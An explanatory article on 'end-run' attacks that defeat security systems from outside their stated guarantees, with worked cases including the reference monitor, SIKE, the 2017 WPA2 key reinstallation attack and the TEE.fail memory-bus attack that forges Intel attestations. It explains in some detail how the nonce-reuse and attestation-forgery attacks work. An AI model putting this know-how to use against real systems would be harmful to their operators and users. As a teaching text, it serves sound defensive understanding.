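# End-run attacks: how safety and security systems are defeated from outside their assumptions

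## What an end run is

An end run is an attack that achieves what a protective system is meant to prevent, even though everything the system's makers guaranteed remains true. Suppose a bank buys a vault door whose manufacturer certifies that it will resist an hour of drilling. Thieves rent the shop next door, tunnel under the wall, come up through the vault's floor and take the money. The certificate is still accurate, because the door can still resist an hour of drilling.

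A thicker door would not have helped the bank. There are many similar cases in computer security, arms control and the newer work of confining AI systems. The security engineer O. Sami Saydjari warned in his lecture slides *Cybersecurity Key Principles* (2020) that when a designer makes one class of attack prohibitively hard, the adversary may simply move to another.

The phrase comes from American football. In an end run, the ball carrier tries to run wide around the defensive end, the player who guards the edge of the line. Merriam-Webster's *End run* dates the noun to 1902 and the verb to 1952. The figurative sense appeared around the middle of the twentieth century, and Dictionary.com's *end run* defines it as "an attempt to surmount a difficulty without confronting it directly". American journalists now use it mostly for law and politics, for instance when a president tries to get around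 a court order that formally stays in force.

In security, "end run" is a descriptive label. No standard technical term covers the whole idea, but several cover parts of it. A bypass is any way of avoiding a control. A side channel is information that leaks from the physical working of a device, such as the time a computation takes or the power it draws. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues software flaws and attack methods, has two entries that come close. *CWE-424* describes a product that fails to protect every path a user can take to a restricted resource. Its example is a web document-sharing tool that kept users from listing certain hidden directories but delivered any file in them to someone who requested it directly. *CAPEC-554*, "functionality bypass", describes an attacker who gets past some or all of the functions that protect a system, often while its users still think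 the protection is in place.

Neither entry means quite the same thing as "end run". CWE-424 describes a weakness in the product, but in many end runs the product has no weakness, as with the vault door. CAPEC-554 includes attacks that switch a protection off, which may well make the guarantee false.

### Guarantees and assumptions

A *guarantee* states exactly what a protective system prevents and under which conditions. It is based on a *threat model*, the designers' list of what an attacker can do and what is out of scope. The door's makers planned for drills but not tunnels. An *assumption* is a condition that must hold for the guarantee to protect anything, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The bank, for example, needed a floor about as strong as its door. The *relying party* is the person or organisation that depends on the guarantee, often without having written it and sometimes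 without having read the conditions. An *outside route* is a path to the protected thing that the guarantee does not cover.

A little notation shows how these fit together. Let C stand for the conditions that the guarantee states, T for "the attacker uses only powers in the threat model", and H for the event that the guarantee rules out. The guarantee is then an implication:

C and T ⇒ not H

The relying party, however, cares about a loss, L. For the bank, L is losing the money, whereas H is somebody drilling through the door within the hour. The guarantee rules out L only if C actually holds, real attackers stay within T, and L cannot happen without H. If any of these assumptions fails, L can happen even though the guarantee remains true.

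In an *in-model attack*, the attacker brings about H using only powers the designers allowed for, under the conditions they stated, which makes the guarantee false. We can tell the two kinds of attack apart by checking whether the guarantee as written is still true after the attack. If it is, the attack was an end run. If it isn't, the attack was in-model, because the guarantee is false only when C, T and H all hold together.

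### The reference monitor

The classic attempt to leave an attacker no way around a system's defences dates from 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and asked a panel of experts how to do this safely. Until then it had mostly put a barrier around each machine and cleared every user to the level of the most secret file on it. Anderson (1972) observed in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that this meant the threat from inside was "eliminated by definition". Shared machines brought the threat back, because a malicious user could have a legitimate account and write programs. Commercial operating systems had no adequate defence against such a user. According to Anderson, their designers had assumed a benign environment in which any apparent violation was an accident.

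The panel built its answer on the *reference monitor*. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a piece of data or a device, and compares it with a list of what the user behind the program may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and permitted operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

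- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The requirement that the system always invoke the monitor is meant to prevent end runs. If some programs run without the monitor's checks, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves. Anderson applied this to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large for anyone to check completely. Several teams had already broken into it in exercises.

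The apparatus also extends beyond the operating system to compilers and linkage editors, the tools that turn a programmer's text into a running program. These can plant a hidden entrance in whatever they produce. Anderson wanted either the tools certified free of such "trap doors" or their output checked independently. Nearly fifty years later, Saydjari was still warning engineers that the source editor, compiler, linker and loader are all open to attack. The hardware, software and tools that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold are together known as its *trusted computing base*. Here "trusted" means only that the guarantee depends on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy.

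Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor, though meant to leave no path unchecked, depended on conditions it could not enforce. It assumed that the system had correctly identified every user at all times, that physical security protected the machine, its storage media and its terminals, that nobody could interfere with the communication lines, and that the hardware worked properly. He thought existing technology could handle the first three, and he worried little about hardware faults because experience with large shared systems had turned up only "a few isolated incidents" that mattered for security. Modern attacks on a server's memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, begin by breaking the assumption about physical security.

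### SIKE, a guarantee that proved false

SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation) is an example of a system that was attacked directly, at its central defense. It was a scheme for agreeing on a secret key over an open connection, designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The American standards agency NIST had been running a selection process for such schemes since 2016, and it advanced SIKE to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. An eavesdropper could see the public keys, but working back from them to a private key was supposed to take more computation than anyone could muster. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* put the intended strength of the smallest version, SIKEp434, roughly on a par with AES-128, a standard cipher with 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys.

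The promise lasted until 30 July, 25 days into the fourth round, when a contributor to NIST's public forum shared a new paper by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two mathematicians at KU Leuven (Doge Protocol, 2022, *Key recovery attack on SIDH*). Their program recovered a SIKEp434 key in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. The later version of the paper, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, gives times of about ten minutes for SIKEp434 and roughly three and a quarter hours for SIKEp751, the strongest version. The best earlier general attack took on the order of the fourth root of p steps, where p is a large prime in the scheme's public description (Castryck and Decru, 2023, in a conference talk of the same title). In SIKEp434 that prime is 434 bits long, so the earlier attack would take about 2<sup>108</sup> steps.

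The attack uses information that the scheme requires each party to publish. Each party's secret is a map from one elliptic curve to another. An elliptic curve is a set of points that satisfy a certain cubic equation and can be added together. For both sides to arrive at the same key, a party (call him Bob) must publish the curve on which his map ends and the points to which it sends two particular points. The attacker guesses a small piece of Bob's map, then uses the two published points to compute a chain of maps between two-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. A theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before anyone proposed the protocol underlying SIKE, implies that if the guess is correct, the chain ends on an object that splits into two elliptic curves. After a wrong guess this should almost never happen, since only about 10 in every p such objects split, where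 p is the large prime the scheme uses. The attacker can therefore check each guess and recover the whole map piece by piece.

This attack is within the threat model, because Castryck and Decru needed only public system parameters and Bob's public key, which the designers had always assumed an eavesdropper would see. NIST requires such schemes to have a formal property called IND-CCA2, which roughly means that an attacker who can get any other message decrypted on request still learns nothing about the one under attack. NIST's *Fourth Round Status Report* (2025) concluded that SIKE "was broken and thus does not satisfy IND-CCA2 security". SIKE's designers acknowledge on the NIST website that it is insecure and that nobody should use it.

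An end run on SIKE, by contrast, would have left its mathematical guarantee intact. For example, an attacker might have recovered a SIKE key by measuring the fluctuating power consumption of a carelessly built smart card. The card's owner would have lost just as much as from a mathematical break. NIST lists resistance to such side-channel attacks among "other desirable security properties", separately from its formal definition of security.

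### End runs and zero-days

It is easy to confuse end runs with zero-days. A *zero-day* is a flaw the defender does not know of when somebody first uses it, so that there were zero days to repair it. The term concerns who knew about the attack. "End run" concerns where the attack lies relative to the guarantee. All four combinations occur:

| | Defenders knew of the weakness | Defenders did not know |
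|---|---|---|
| **In-model attack** | Flaws in the Honeywell 6000 operating system that let a user's program subvert its security controls, on record by 1972 | The break of SIKE in July 2022 |
| **End run** | Attacks on the memory bus of servers whose makers had placed physical access out of scope | The 2017 key reinstallation attack on WPA2, the standard encryption for Wi-Fi |

The Honeywell entry is the hardest to classify. The system's controls were supposed to keep one user out of another's data, but Anderson reported major flaws that let anyone able to write programs on the machine defeat them, so the promise was false. One could reply that the designers never meant the controls to withstand a malicious user, in which case the attack belongs a row lower. SIKE is a clearer case. Dustin Moody, who spoke for NIST in Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody*, said the agency had seen no weaknesses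 in SIKE until the paper appeared. Strictly speaking, the attack wasn't a zero-day only because its discoverers published it instead of using it.

An attack moves to the left-hand column the day someone publishes it, but it changes rows only if somebody rewrites the guarantee. A maker will usually fix a known flaw inside the guarantee or withdraw the product, as SIKE's designers did, because the flaw is embarrassing. A known route outside the guarantee can stay open for years, because the maker can truthfully say it was never in scope.

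*Zero-day-style exposure* is the risk from routes, inside or outside the model, that defenders learn of only when somebody uses them. Its probability is hard to estimate because nobody can count undiscovered routes.

### Where outside routes run

The section "Assume Adversaries Don't Play Fair" in the *Adversaries* chapter of Saydjari's textbook *Engineering Trustworthy Systems* lists eight tactics: going around controls, going beneath them, attacking the weakest link, violating a design assumption, using maintenance modes, social engineering, subverting insiders by bribery and blackmail, and taking advantage of temporary bypasses. Attacking the weakest link is advice on choosing a target and could apply to any of the others. The other seven fall into five groups.

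An attacker goes *around* a control by taking a path that is at the same level but that the control does not cover. Examples are the tunnel under the bank and the direct request for a file in MITRE's hidden directory.

An attacker goes *beneath* a control by attacking something it runs on. A password check in an application depends on the operating system, the operating system depends on the processor and the memory chips, and all of them depend on the tools that built them. An attacker who controls a lower layer can read or alter what the upper one handles, even while the password check continues to accept and reject passwords correctly. Saydjari advises designers to assume that an adversary has co-opted some part of the system during its design, building, testing, deployment or maintenance.

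Some routes go through people. A clerk with authority to open a file can open it on an attacker's behalf, and even a flawless reference monitor will approve the request because it comes from an authorised user. Saydjari distinguishes the clerk who falls for a trick from the one who takes a bribe or gives in to blackmail. Training may help the first clerk but not the second, who already knows what is going on.

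*Maintenance modes* are states in which the normal protection is off so that engineers can repair or update the system. One example is access through a service port with its own password. Temporary bypasses also count, such as a firewall rule that somebody relaxed for an afternoon and forgot to restore. Designers tend to write guarantees for normal operation, so a guarantee may not apply while the system is in a service mode. Anderson had a related worry about manufacturers, who at the time nearly always maintained and improved the software. The Air Force had no way to certify that their changes did not include a trap door.

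The last group is the *broken design assumption*. In a loose sense every outside route breaks one, but the group is useful for attacks that come through the channel the control guards and succeed because something the designers took for granted is false. Side channels are the standard case. In *Risks of Relying on Cryptography* (Schneier on Security, 1999), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalled that academic researchers once attacked ciphers using only the plaintext and the ciphertext. After the first paper on side channels, they began to look at other leaks and at faults an attacker could cause. Schneier also recalled an employee of the US National Security Agency describing a sneaky trick that had beaten a certain system. Schneier objected that it was cheating, and the man stared at him in disbelief.

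The groups overlap. For example, an attack on the memory bus goes beneath the operating system and also breaks an assumption about who can touch the machine. The groups are meant to help people look for gaps, so the list should probably be longer. Saydjari's catalogue of attack classes adds supply chains, signals interception, electronic warfare and physical attacks intended to affect computers. He notes that a mechanism useful against one class can be useless against the rest, so three layers of defence against network intruders may do nothing to stop an attack through a supplier.

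### Is an end run just a badly drawn guarantee?

A sceptic can say that nothing special happened at the bank, and that the manufacturer guaranteed the wrong thing. If it had guaranteed the money instead of the door, the tunnel would have made the guarantee false, like any other successful attack. For any end run, one can write a stronger guarantee, "nobody brings about L by any means", which the attack makes false. Whether an attack counts as an end run would then depend on how the guarantee was worded.

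Whether an attack counts as an end run does depend on how the guarantee is worded. A stronger guarantee is easy to write, but nobody can support it with evidence. A manufacturer can test whether a door withstands an hour of drilling, but no test covers every way of emptying a vault. Anderson insisted on a small mechanism for the same reason, because people could not examine a large one completely. A guarantee must be narrow to be tested, so it leaves some attacks out. People also tend to reword it only after an attack has shown them what it left out.

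The distinction matters mainly when someone has to decide what to do next. After SIKE was broken, there was nothing around the scheme to fix, because the flaw was in the scheme itself. The attack also affected schemes that rested on similar mathematics, among them B-SIDH and k-SIDH. Castryck and Decru could also name schemes that it did not obviously reach, such as CSIDH and SQISign, which do not publish the extra points. An end run calls for a different response. The evidence for the vault door's guarantee is as good as before, so more drilling tests would waste money, and another manufacturer's door with the same certificate would leave the bank just as exposed. The bank needs to examine its floor instead.

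The objection does have force where the guarantee is vague. If the supplier promised only that a product was "secure", there is no specific promise to test the attack against, and two reasonable people may classify the same attack differently, as with the Honeywell machine. (A flat promise that something is "unbreakable" cannot suffer an end run, since any break refutes it.) The objection also has force when a supplier deliberately words the guarantee narrowly to exclude the most likely attack, then answers every complaint by pointing to the certificate. Such an attack is an end run by the test, but the guarantee is also badly written. Whether the supplier or the relying party should have foreseen the attack is a separate question, and the answer will often depend on how clearly the supplier stated the conditions.

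## Wi-Fi encryption and the 2017 key reinstallation attack

WPA2 (Wi-Fi Protected Access 2) encrypts the radio traffic between a device such as a laptop and an access point, usually a router. Researchers had proved mathematically that its two main parts were secure, which gave it more precise guarantees than most everyday technology. Although both proofs were correct, in October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published a way to read WPA2 traffic without knowing the password.

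### The four-way handshake

The laptop and the access point start with a shared secret, the master key. On a home network both compute it from the Wi-Fi password. They don't encrypt traffic with the master key itself. Whenever the laptop joins the network, the two sides agree on a fresh session key by exchanging four messages:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The laptop chooses a random number of its own, computes the session key and sends its number to the access point.
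3. The access point computes the same session key and sends the laptop a further key, the group key, which protects broadcasts to every device on the network.
4. The laptop confirms that it has received message 3.

The session key depends on the master key, the two random numbers and the hardware addresses of both devices. An eavesdropper can see all of these except the master key. Messages 2, 3 and 4 also carry a checksum that nobody can compute without the session key, so each side can tell that the other knows the master key.

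A device computes the session key before it starts using it. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, distinguish deriving a key from installing it, which means making it ready to encrypt traffic. The laptop installs the key after message 3 arrives, and the access point does so after message 4.

### What the proofs established

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) analysed the handshake shortly after 802.11i, an amendment to the Wi-Fi standard, introduced it. The paper proved that the session key stays secret and that each side can be sure whom it is talking to. The attacker in its model could intercept, reorder or delete any message and send messages of its own, as Sundararajan (2008) explained in a Stanford lecture, *Proving IEEE 802.11i Secure*. The attacker could not break the cryptography,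 which the proof treated as perfect.

In *The Security Proof of a 4-Way Handshake Protocol in IEEE 802.11i*, Zhang, Ma and Moon (2005) concluded that the handshake also had "universal composition security", a property meant for protocols that must stay secure when run alongside others.

After the handshake, a separate protocol encrypts the traffic with the session key. On most networks this is CCMP, which is based on the AES cipher. Jakob Jonsson published a security proof for CCMP's method of encryption in 2002. The proof applies only if an input called the nonce, short for "number used once", never repeats under the same key.

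Sundararajan's lecture concluded that "802.11i is secure". In an exercise on the last substantive slide, students had to devise two protocols that are each secure alone, but one of which becomes insecure when someone runs both.

### Why the nonce must not repeat

In CCMP the nonce is essentially a packet number. It starts at zero when a device installs the key and goes up by one with every packet. CCMP uses the session key and the nonce to compute a *keystream*, a string of random-looking bits, and combines it with the plaintext by XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The receiver computes the same keystream and applies XOR again to restore the plaintext.

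Suppose a device goes back to an earlier packet number and encrypts two different packets with the same keystream. The table shows one byte from each packet.

| | Hexadecimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Keystream | 5A | 0101 1010 |
| First plaintext (the letter A) | 41 | 0100 0001 |
| First ciphertext | 1B | 0001 1011 |
| Second plaintext (the letter B) | 42 | 0100 0010 |
| Second ciphertext | 18 | 0001 1000 |
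| XOR of the two ciphertexts | 03 | 0000 0011 |

An eavesdropper sees only 1B and 18. Combining them gives 03, which is also the XOR of the two plaintexts, because the keystream K cancels out:

(P<sub>1</sub> ⊕ K) ⊕ (P<sub>2</sub> ⊕ K) = P<sub>1</sub> ⊕ P<sub>2</sub>

If the eavesdropper can guess that the first byte was 41, the second must be 41 ⊕ 03 = 42. The guess also reveals the keystream byte, 1B ⊕ 41 = 5A, which decrypts the same position in any other packet with the same packet number. These guesses are often easy because internet traffic contains a lot of predictable content, such as standard headers. The eavesdropper still doesn't learn the session key from which CCMP computed 5A.

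### Installing the same key twice

Radio messages often get lost. If the access point doesn't receive message 4, it treats message 3 as lost and sends it again. The standard requires the laptop to accept the repeat and install the session key again, which resets the packet number to zero. Vanhoef called the idea behind the attack "rather trivial in hindsight" in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017).

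To exploit the flaw, an attacker gets between the laptop and the access point by cloning the access point on another radio channel. The clone must have the same hardware address as the original, or the two sides would compute different session keys and the handshake would fail. The attacker can now block and delay messages but can't yet read them. The attacker passes on the first three messages of the handshake and holds back the fourth. This completes the handshake on the laptop's side, so the laptop installs the key and starts sending encrypted packets. The access point hasn't received message 4, so it sends message 3 again. When the attacker delivers it, the laptop reinstalls the key and restarts its packet numbering. The longer the attacker delays the resent message, the more packet numbers repeat.

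The attacker doesn't forge any messages but needs the access point to send a new message 3. Handshake messages carry their own counter, so a copy of the old message 3 would fail. Radio noise can trigger the same sequence by accident, and Vanhoef observed that some devices may already have been reusing nonces without an attacker.

Against CCMP, the attacker can decrypt and replay packets, which is enough to take over a connection and insert malicious content into a web page that has no encryption of its own. Against TKIP and GCMP, two other Wi-Fi encryption protocols, the attacker can also forge packets.

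The attack was most damaging on Linux and Android. From version 2.4 onwards, wpa_supplicant, a common Wi-Fi program on Linux, installed an all-zero key when message 3 arrived again. This appears to have been caused by a remark in the standard suggesting that devices clear the session key from memory after installing it. Android uses a modified version of the same program, and according to Vanhoef, half of Android phones were vulnerable.

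### What stayed true and what the proofs left out

Vanhoef said explicitly that the attack does not violate the handshake's security proof. The attacker never learns the session key and can't forge handshake messages, so can't impersonate either side. Even on Android the negotiated key stayed secret, though the phone had stopped using it.

In the earlier notation, the handshake proof rules out an event H, in which the attacker learns the key or impersonates one of the parties. The loss L, a stranger reading the traffic, happened without H. The encryption proof also remained valid, because it guaranteed confidentiality only under a condition C, that nonces never repeat, and reinstalling the key broke C. Neither proof showed that a device would install each key only once, so together they did not establish that the protocol was secure.

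Vanhoef traced the gap to two omissions. The proofs did not model when a device should install a key, and nobody had combined them. Cremers and colleagues later found three simplifications in the 2005 handshake proof, each of which would have hidden the attack on its own:

- It did not model the properties of the encryption.
- It included only one of the protocol's counters, the group key's sequence number, and assumed that this number always rises. On devices that follow the standard it can fall.
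- It treated the handshake as a straight line of messages, without the loop that lets message 3 arrive twice.

A careful reader could still have thought that the 2005 work by He and colleagues covered lost messages, because they wrote that their proof held for a variety of ways of recovering from failure. Sundararajan listed a handshake timeout among the possible failures and called the protocol safe under error handling. It was safe in the theorem's sense, since the key stayed secret and the parties were who they seemed to be. The stronger property that Zhang, Ma and Moon proved didn't help either. A composition guarantee covers a protocol only as it was modelled, and their model probably didn't include a laptop installing the same key twice.

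### Why nobody noticed for fourteen years

The cryptographer Matthew Green (2017), in *Falling through the KRACKs*, put much of the blame on the IEEE, the engineering association that publishes the Wi-Fi standard. The IEEE writes its standards in private meetings, and outside researchers then have trouble obtaining them. It gives away some standards, including this one, but only six months after publication. By then, Green complained, manufacturers have already built them into products.

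The text of 802.11i was also vague, giving fragments of pseudo-code that described how a device should process handshake messages but not when. A later amendment, 802.11r, included a proper diagram of the states a device passes through. Vanhoef used that diagram to explain the attack, and it clearly shows the loop from "done" back to another message 3.

Green thought the critical problem was that people had examined the handshake and the encryption closely but separately. He attributed this to the difficulty of analyzing them together, since the number of cases to check grows exponentially with the number of parts. A reader commented on the post that combining the proofs would not have been hard, and that a proof would have revealed the bug if the standards body had required one before approving the protocol.

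The later evidence partly supports each of them. Cremers and colleagues needed about 70 intermediate and final results for their combined proof, and they considered a direct proof of the main properties impossible. But apart from a few steps that needed human guidance, the whole computation took only about two hours on an eight-core machine, with nearly all of that time spent on two results about nonces. Finding the bug should also have been much easier than proving that no others existed. Mathy Vanhoef found it without a proof, while rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code to check some claims in another paper. He saw a line that installed the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

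In October 2015 the programmers of wpa_supplicant partly fixed the flaw by changing the program so that a repeated message 3 would no longer install the all-zero key. They were thinking only of messages lost to noise, so nobody treated the change as an urgent security fix or added it to older versions. An attacker could also get around it by injecting a forged message 1 at the right moment. Anderson had written in 1972 that operating system designers likewise took every apparent violation for an accident.

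### Repairing the protocol

The obvious fix is to stop a device from resetting its counters when it is told to install a key it already has, and the IEEE added such a rule to the standard. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) then used Wi-Fi's power-saving mode to bypass the rule for the group key.

A device in this mode can sleep through changes of the group key, so the access point sends it the current one when it wakes. The attacker holds that message back until the network has routinely replaced the group key twice. Devices have two slots for group keys, so only the second replacement overwrites the old key. The attacker then delivers the delayed message. The device compares the old key with the one now in the slot and, because they differ, installs the old key with its old counter, which lets the attacker replay old broadcasts. This is less serious than reading a laptop's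 private traffic, but the official rule was supposed to prevent it.

Manufacturers' patches had problems too. Apple's patch for macOS stopped the original attack, but Vanhoef and Piessens found that the patched system reused its random number whenever it refreshed the session key. Access points running the popular program hostapd had the same fault. A new number from either device would have changed the key, but when a Mac connected to one of these access points, both reused their old numbers, so every refresh produced the old key and the devices reinstalled it. Apple fixed the fault in macOS in the next release.

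Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a stronger rule for group keys, but the IEEE had not adopted it when their paper appeared. They concluded that preventing reinstallation was "harder than expected" and called for a formal model of the standard.

Cremers and colleagues built a model of Wi-Fi encryption in 2020 with the Tamarin prover, a program that searches for either a proof of a security property or an attack that violates it. Their model included retransmissions, the counters, group keys and sleep mode. It also assumed that an attacker who obtained two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce would immediately learn the key. Real attackers usually learn less, so a proof of security against this attacker is stronger than necessary.

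The new rule changed what it meant to prove that a key stays secret. In the 2005 model the key could remain secret however often a device repeated its nonces. In the 2020 model any repetition gives the key away, so a proof of secrecy has to show that no harmful repetition occurs. Without the repairs, Tamarin found the key reinstallation attacks. With two of the repairs that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, it could prove that the master, session and group keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides:

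- A device must not reset or change the nonce of a key that it currently has installed.
- A device must delete its group key before it enters sleep mode.

The larger proof also assumes, for instance, that messages leave a device in the order they joined the queue, and that a single connection never runs the four-way handshake and a group key update at the same time. It leaves open whether an attacker can still make a device reinstall an old group key, because the resulting replays break none of the properties proved. It excludes side channels, the rest of the Wi-Fi standard and errors in particular products. One such error, Kr00k, which caused some Wi-Fi chips to keep sending data after a device had disconnected, was already public.

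### An attack from inside the network

The most important recent attack outside this model comes from people who are allowed on the network. Many routers offer *client isolation*, which is meant to stop devices on the same Wi-Fi network from attacking one another. *AirSnitch* (Zhou, Pu and colleagues, including Vanhoef, 2026) describes ways around it that worked on every router the team tested: five recent home models and two open-source router systems. The attacks also affect WPA3, the successor to WPA2.

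One of the attacks closely resembles the 2017 case. An access point often runs several networks, such as one for staff and one for guests, and a switch inside it records which network each hardware address is on. The attacker joins the guest network with valid credentials but under the victim's hardware address. The switch then records the victim's address as being on the guest network and sends the victim's incoming traffic there. The access point encrypts this traffic with the attacker's session key, so the attacker can read it without learning the victim's key. If the guest network is open, the access point sends the traffic unencrypted.

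The 2020 model contains no such switch, so this attack is an end run on its guarantee. Another of the attacks uses the group key, which every device on the network normally receives. The attacker encrypts a message to one victim as if it were a broadcast from the access point, and the victim accepts it. The theorem holds here too, because it guarantees the group key's secrecy only if no attacker has any participant's master key, and an insider legitimately has one.

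It is harder to say how these attacks relate to client isolation itself, because there is often no exact guarantee to compare them with. The Wi-Fi standard doesn't define the feature, and Zhou and colleagues found that manufacturers implement it inconsistently.

### End run or defect?

The key reinstallation attack was an end run around the 2005 handshake proof, but it exploited a plain defect in the Wi-Fi standard. The standard was meant to keep traffic private, yet devices that followed it exposed that traffic to an attacker within radio range. Windows and iOS escaped the main attack because they broke the standard by refusing a repeated message 3, although both remained open to a variant that targets the group key.

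The 2017 attack did not contradict the 2005 proof of the handshake, but it may have contradicted a broader claim in a paper published months earlier by some of the same authors. In *Security Analysis and Improvements for IEEE 802.11i*, He and Mitchell considered the whole protocol and wrote that, under their threat model, it "appears to provide effective data confidentiality and integrity" when it uses CCMP. If that threat model let the attacker block and delay messages, as the later proof's did, the 2017 attack was an in-model attack that showed the claim to be false.

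The handshake proof assumed that the group key's number always rises, but on real devices it doesn't. One could object that the proof was therefore defective too, since it covered a slightly different protocol, and that the attack didn't get around a guarantee about WPA2 because there had never been one. The objection is sound for the claim "802.11i is secure" on the slide, which went beyond what anyone had proved. It is weaker for the theorem about the session key, because the attack left that key secret on real devices as well as in the model. The 2020 analysis reached the same conclusion for patched devices under harsher conditions.

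Because the defect was in the standard, every manufacturer had to check its products in 2017, including those that had implemented the standard faithfully. The repair could leave the proved parts alone, since they were sound. Patched devices sent the same handshake messages as before and could still connect to unpatched ones, and nobody needed a new cipher or Wi-Fi password.

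## Confidential computing and attacks on the memory bus

The 2017 attack surprised the people who wrote the Wi-Fi standard as much as the people who used it. In confidential computing, the chipmakers knew of an outside route of attack and had acknowledged it in print years before researchers made it cheap, but it still surprised many of the people who relied on the chips.

Confidential computing means running a program on somebody else's computer without letting the owner see the data. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before searching it or training a model on it. Whoever controls the machine, such as a cloud company renting out the server, can then read the data.

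### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or secure enclave, is a protected area that a processor closes to all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Schneier (2025) explained in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEEs separate the cloud provider, which runs the chip, from the chipmaker, which secures it, and the customer, who controls the data.

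Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects part of a program. Intel's newer TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer. One server can run many virtual machines, and the hypervisor, the software that manages them, can normally read all their memory. TDX and SEV-SNP block this access, partly by encrypting the memory. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) describes AMD's method, in which an encryption engine on the processor chip encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor has no access to the key.

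A distant customer can't see any of this, so a dishonest operator could run the program on an unprotected server and claim it was protected. *Attestation* is supposed to rule that out. In AMD's version, the customer sends a virtual machine to the cloud, and the chip's firmware loads it and returns a signed measurement, a kind of fingerprint of its initial contents. AMD has vouched for the chip's identity key, so the customer can check that the response comes from a genuine AMD chip. If the measurement is also correct, the customer sends the secrets the virtual machine needs, such as the key to its disk. Intel's attestations work similarly and also show whether the platform has the latest security updates, with "UpToDate" as the best status.

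Uses of confidential computing include confidential cryptocurrency transactions, training proprietary AI models and protecting end-to-end encrypted chats, according to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page. Some cryptocurrency networks let any computer join if it presents a valid attestation.

AI companies rely on TEEs because they often run models on Nvidia GPUs in other people's data centres, whose owners might copy the model or read users' prompts. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs therefore have a confidential mode that encrypts everything passing between the GPU and the main processor. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the mode works only if the main processor supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. A protected virtual machine on that processor agrees on a key with the GPU and checks the GPU's attestation before any work starts, so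 the GPU's protection depends on Intel's or AMD's.

### TEE.fail

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail in October 2025. They built an *interposer*, a device placed between a server's processor and one of its memory modules, and used it to record the traffic on the memory bus. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at under $1,000 for a setup built with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had cited about $170,000 for such a setup.

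The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. An outsider would find both hard to get, but whoever owns the machine already has them. The interposer captures only part of the memory traffic, and control of the operating system lets the attacker route the data they want through that part. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual estimated in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

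The interposer records only encrypted data, but the encryption is *deterministic*, meaning the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. The attack exploits this without breaking the cipher. Suppose a hospital's program keeps writing a test result, positive or negative, to one location, and nothing else in that block of memory changes. An observer sees only two different ciphertexts. By submitting one sample whose result is already known, the observer can learn which ciphertext means positive and which means negative, then read every later patient's result without the key.

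Wi-Fi encryption avoids this by numbering its packets. The observer here learns only whether two pieces of data are equal, which is less than a Wi-Fi eavesdropper learns when packet numbers repeat, but it can be enough to recover a secret key. For example, software that makes digital signatures may look up values in a small table, choosing each entry according to part of the key. An observer who can recognise the entries by their ciphertexts can work out the key from the order of the look-ups.

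Nertney and Mandakolathur had written two months earlier that encrypting a repeated message the same way each time would be "unacceptable" on the link to the GPU, because an attacker might learn from the repetition. Nvidia therefore varies the encryption with every message on that link. For data in the server's main memory, it relies on whatever the processor's maker provides.

Intel's earlier SGX chips for PCs used stronger encryption and also detected tampering and the replay of old data, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Servers need far more, and Chuang and colleagues attributed the weaker design of the server chips to Intel's wish to raise the limit to a terabyte.

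### What the attack exposed

On Intel servers with "UpToDate" status, the team extracted the key used to certify the machine's attestations, which defeated both SGX and TDX. With that key they could sign an attestation for any computer, including one with no protection. The Ritual engineer noted that one forged attestation contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

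Researchers extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest servers. AMD had added Ciphertext Hiding to stop the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it can't stop a device on the memory bus from doing so. The signing program, OpenSSL, was written to take the same time whatever the key. This is a standard defence against side channels, but it doesn't protect against someone observing the memory.

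The TEE.fail team used a forged Intel attestation to present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, without needing to break the encryption on Nvidia's GPUs. They could then run AI workloads with no TEE protection while the customer's checks still passed. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

A stolen attestation key affects more than the server it came from. A customer's server may be guarded, but the customer relies only on a signed statement to verify it, and a thief could produce the same statement with a key taken from an unguarded server elsewhere. Anyone relying on Intel's attestation alone therefore depends on the physical security of every machine whose key Intel still accepts. Governments using attestation to verify an AI agreement would face the same problem.

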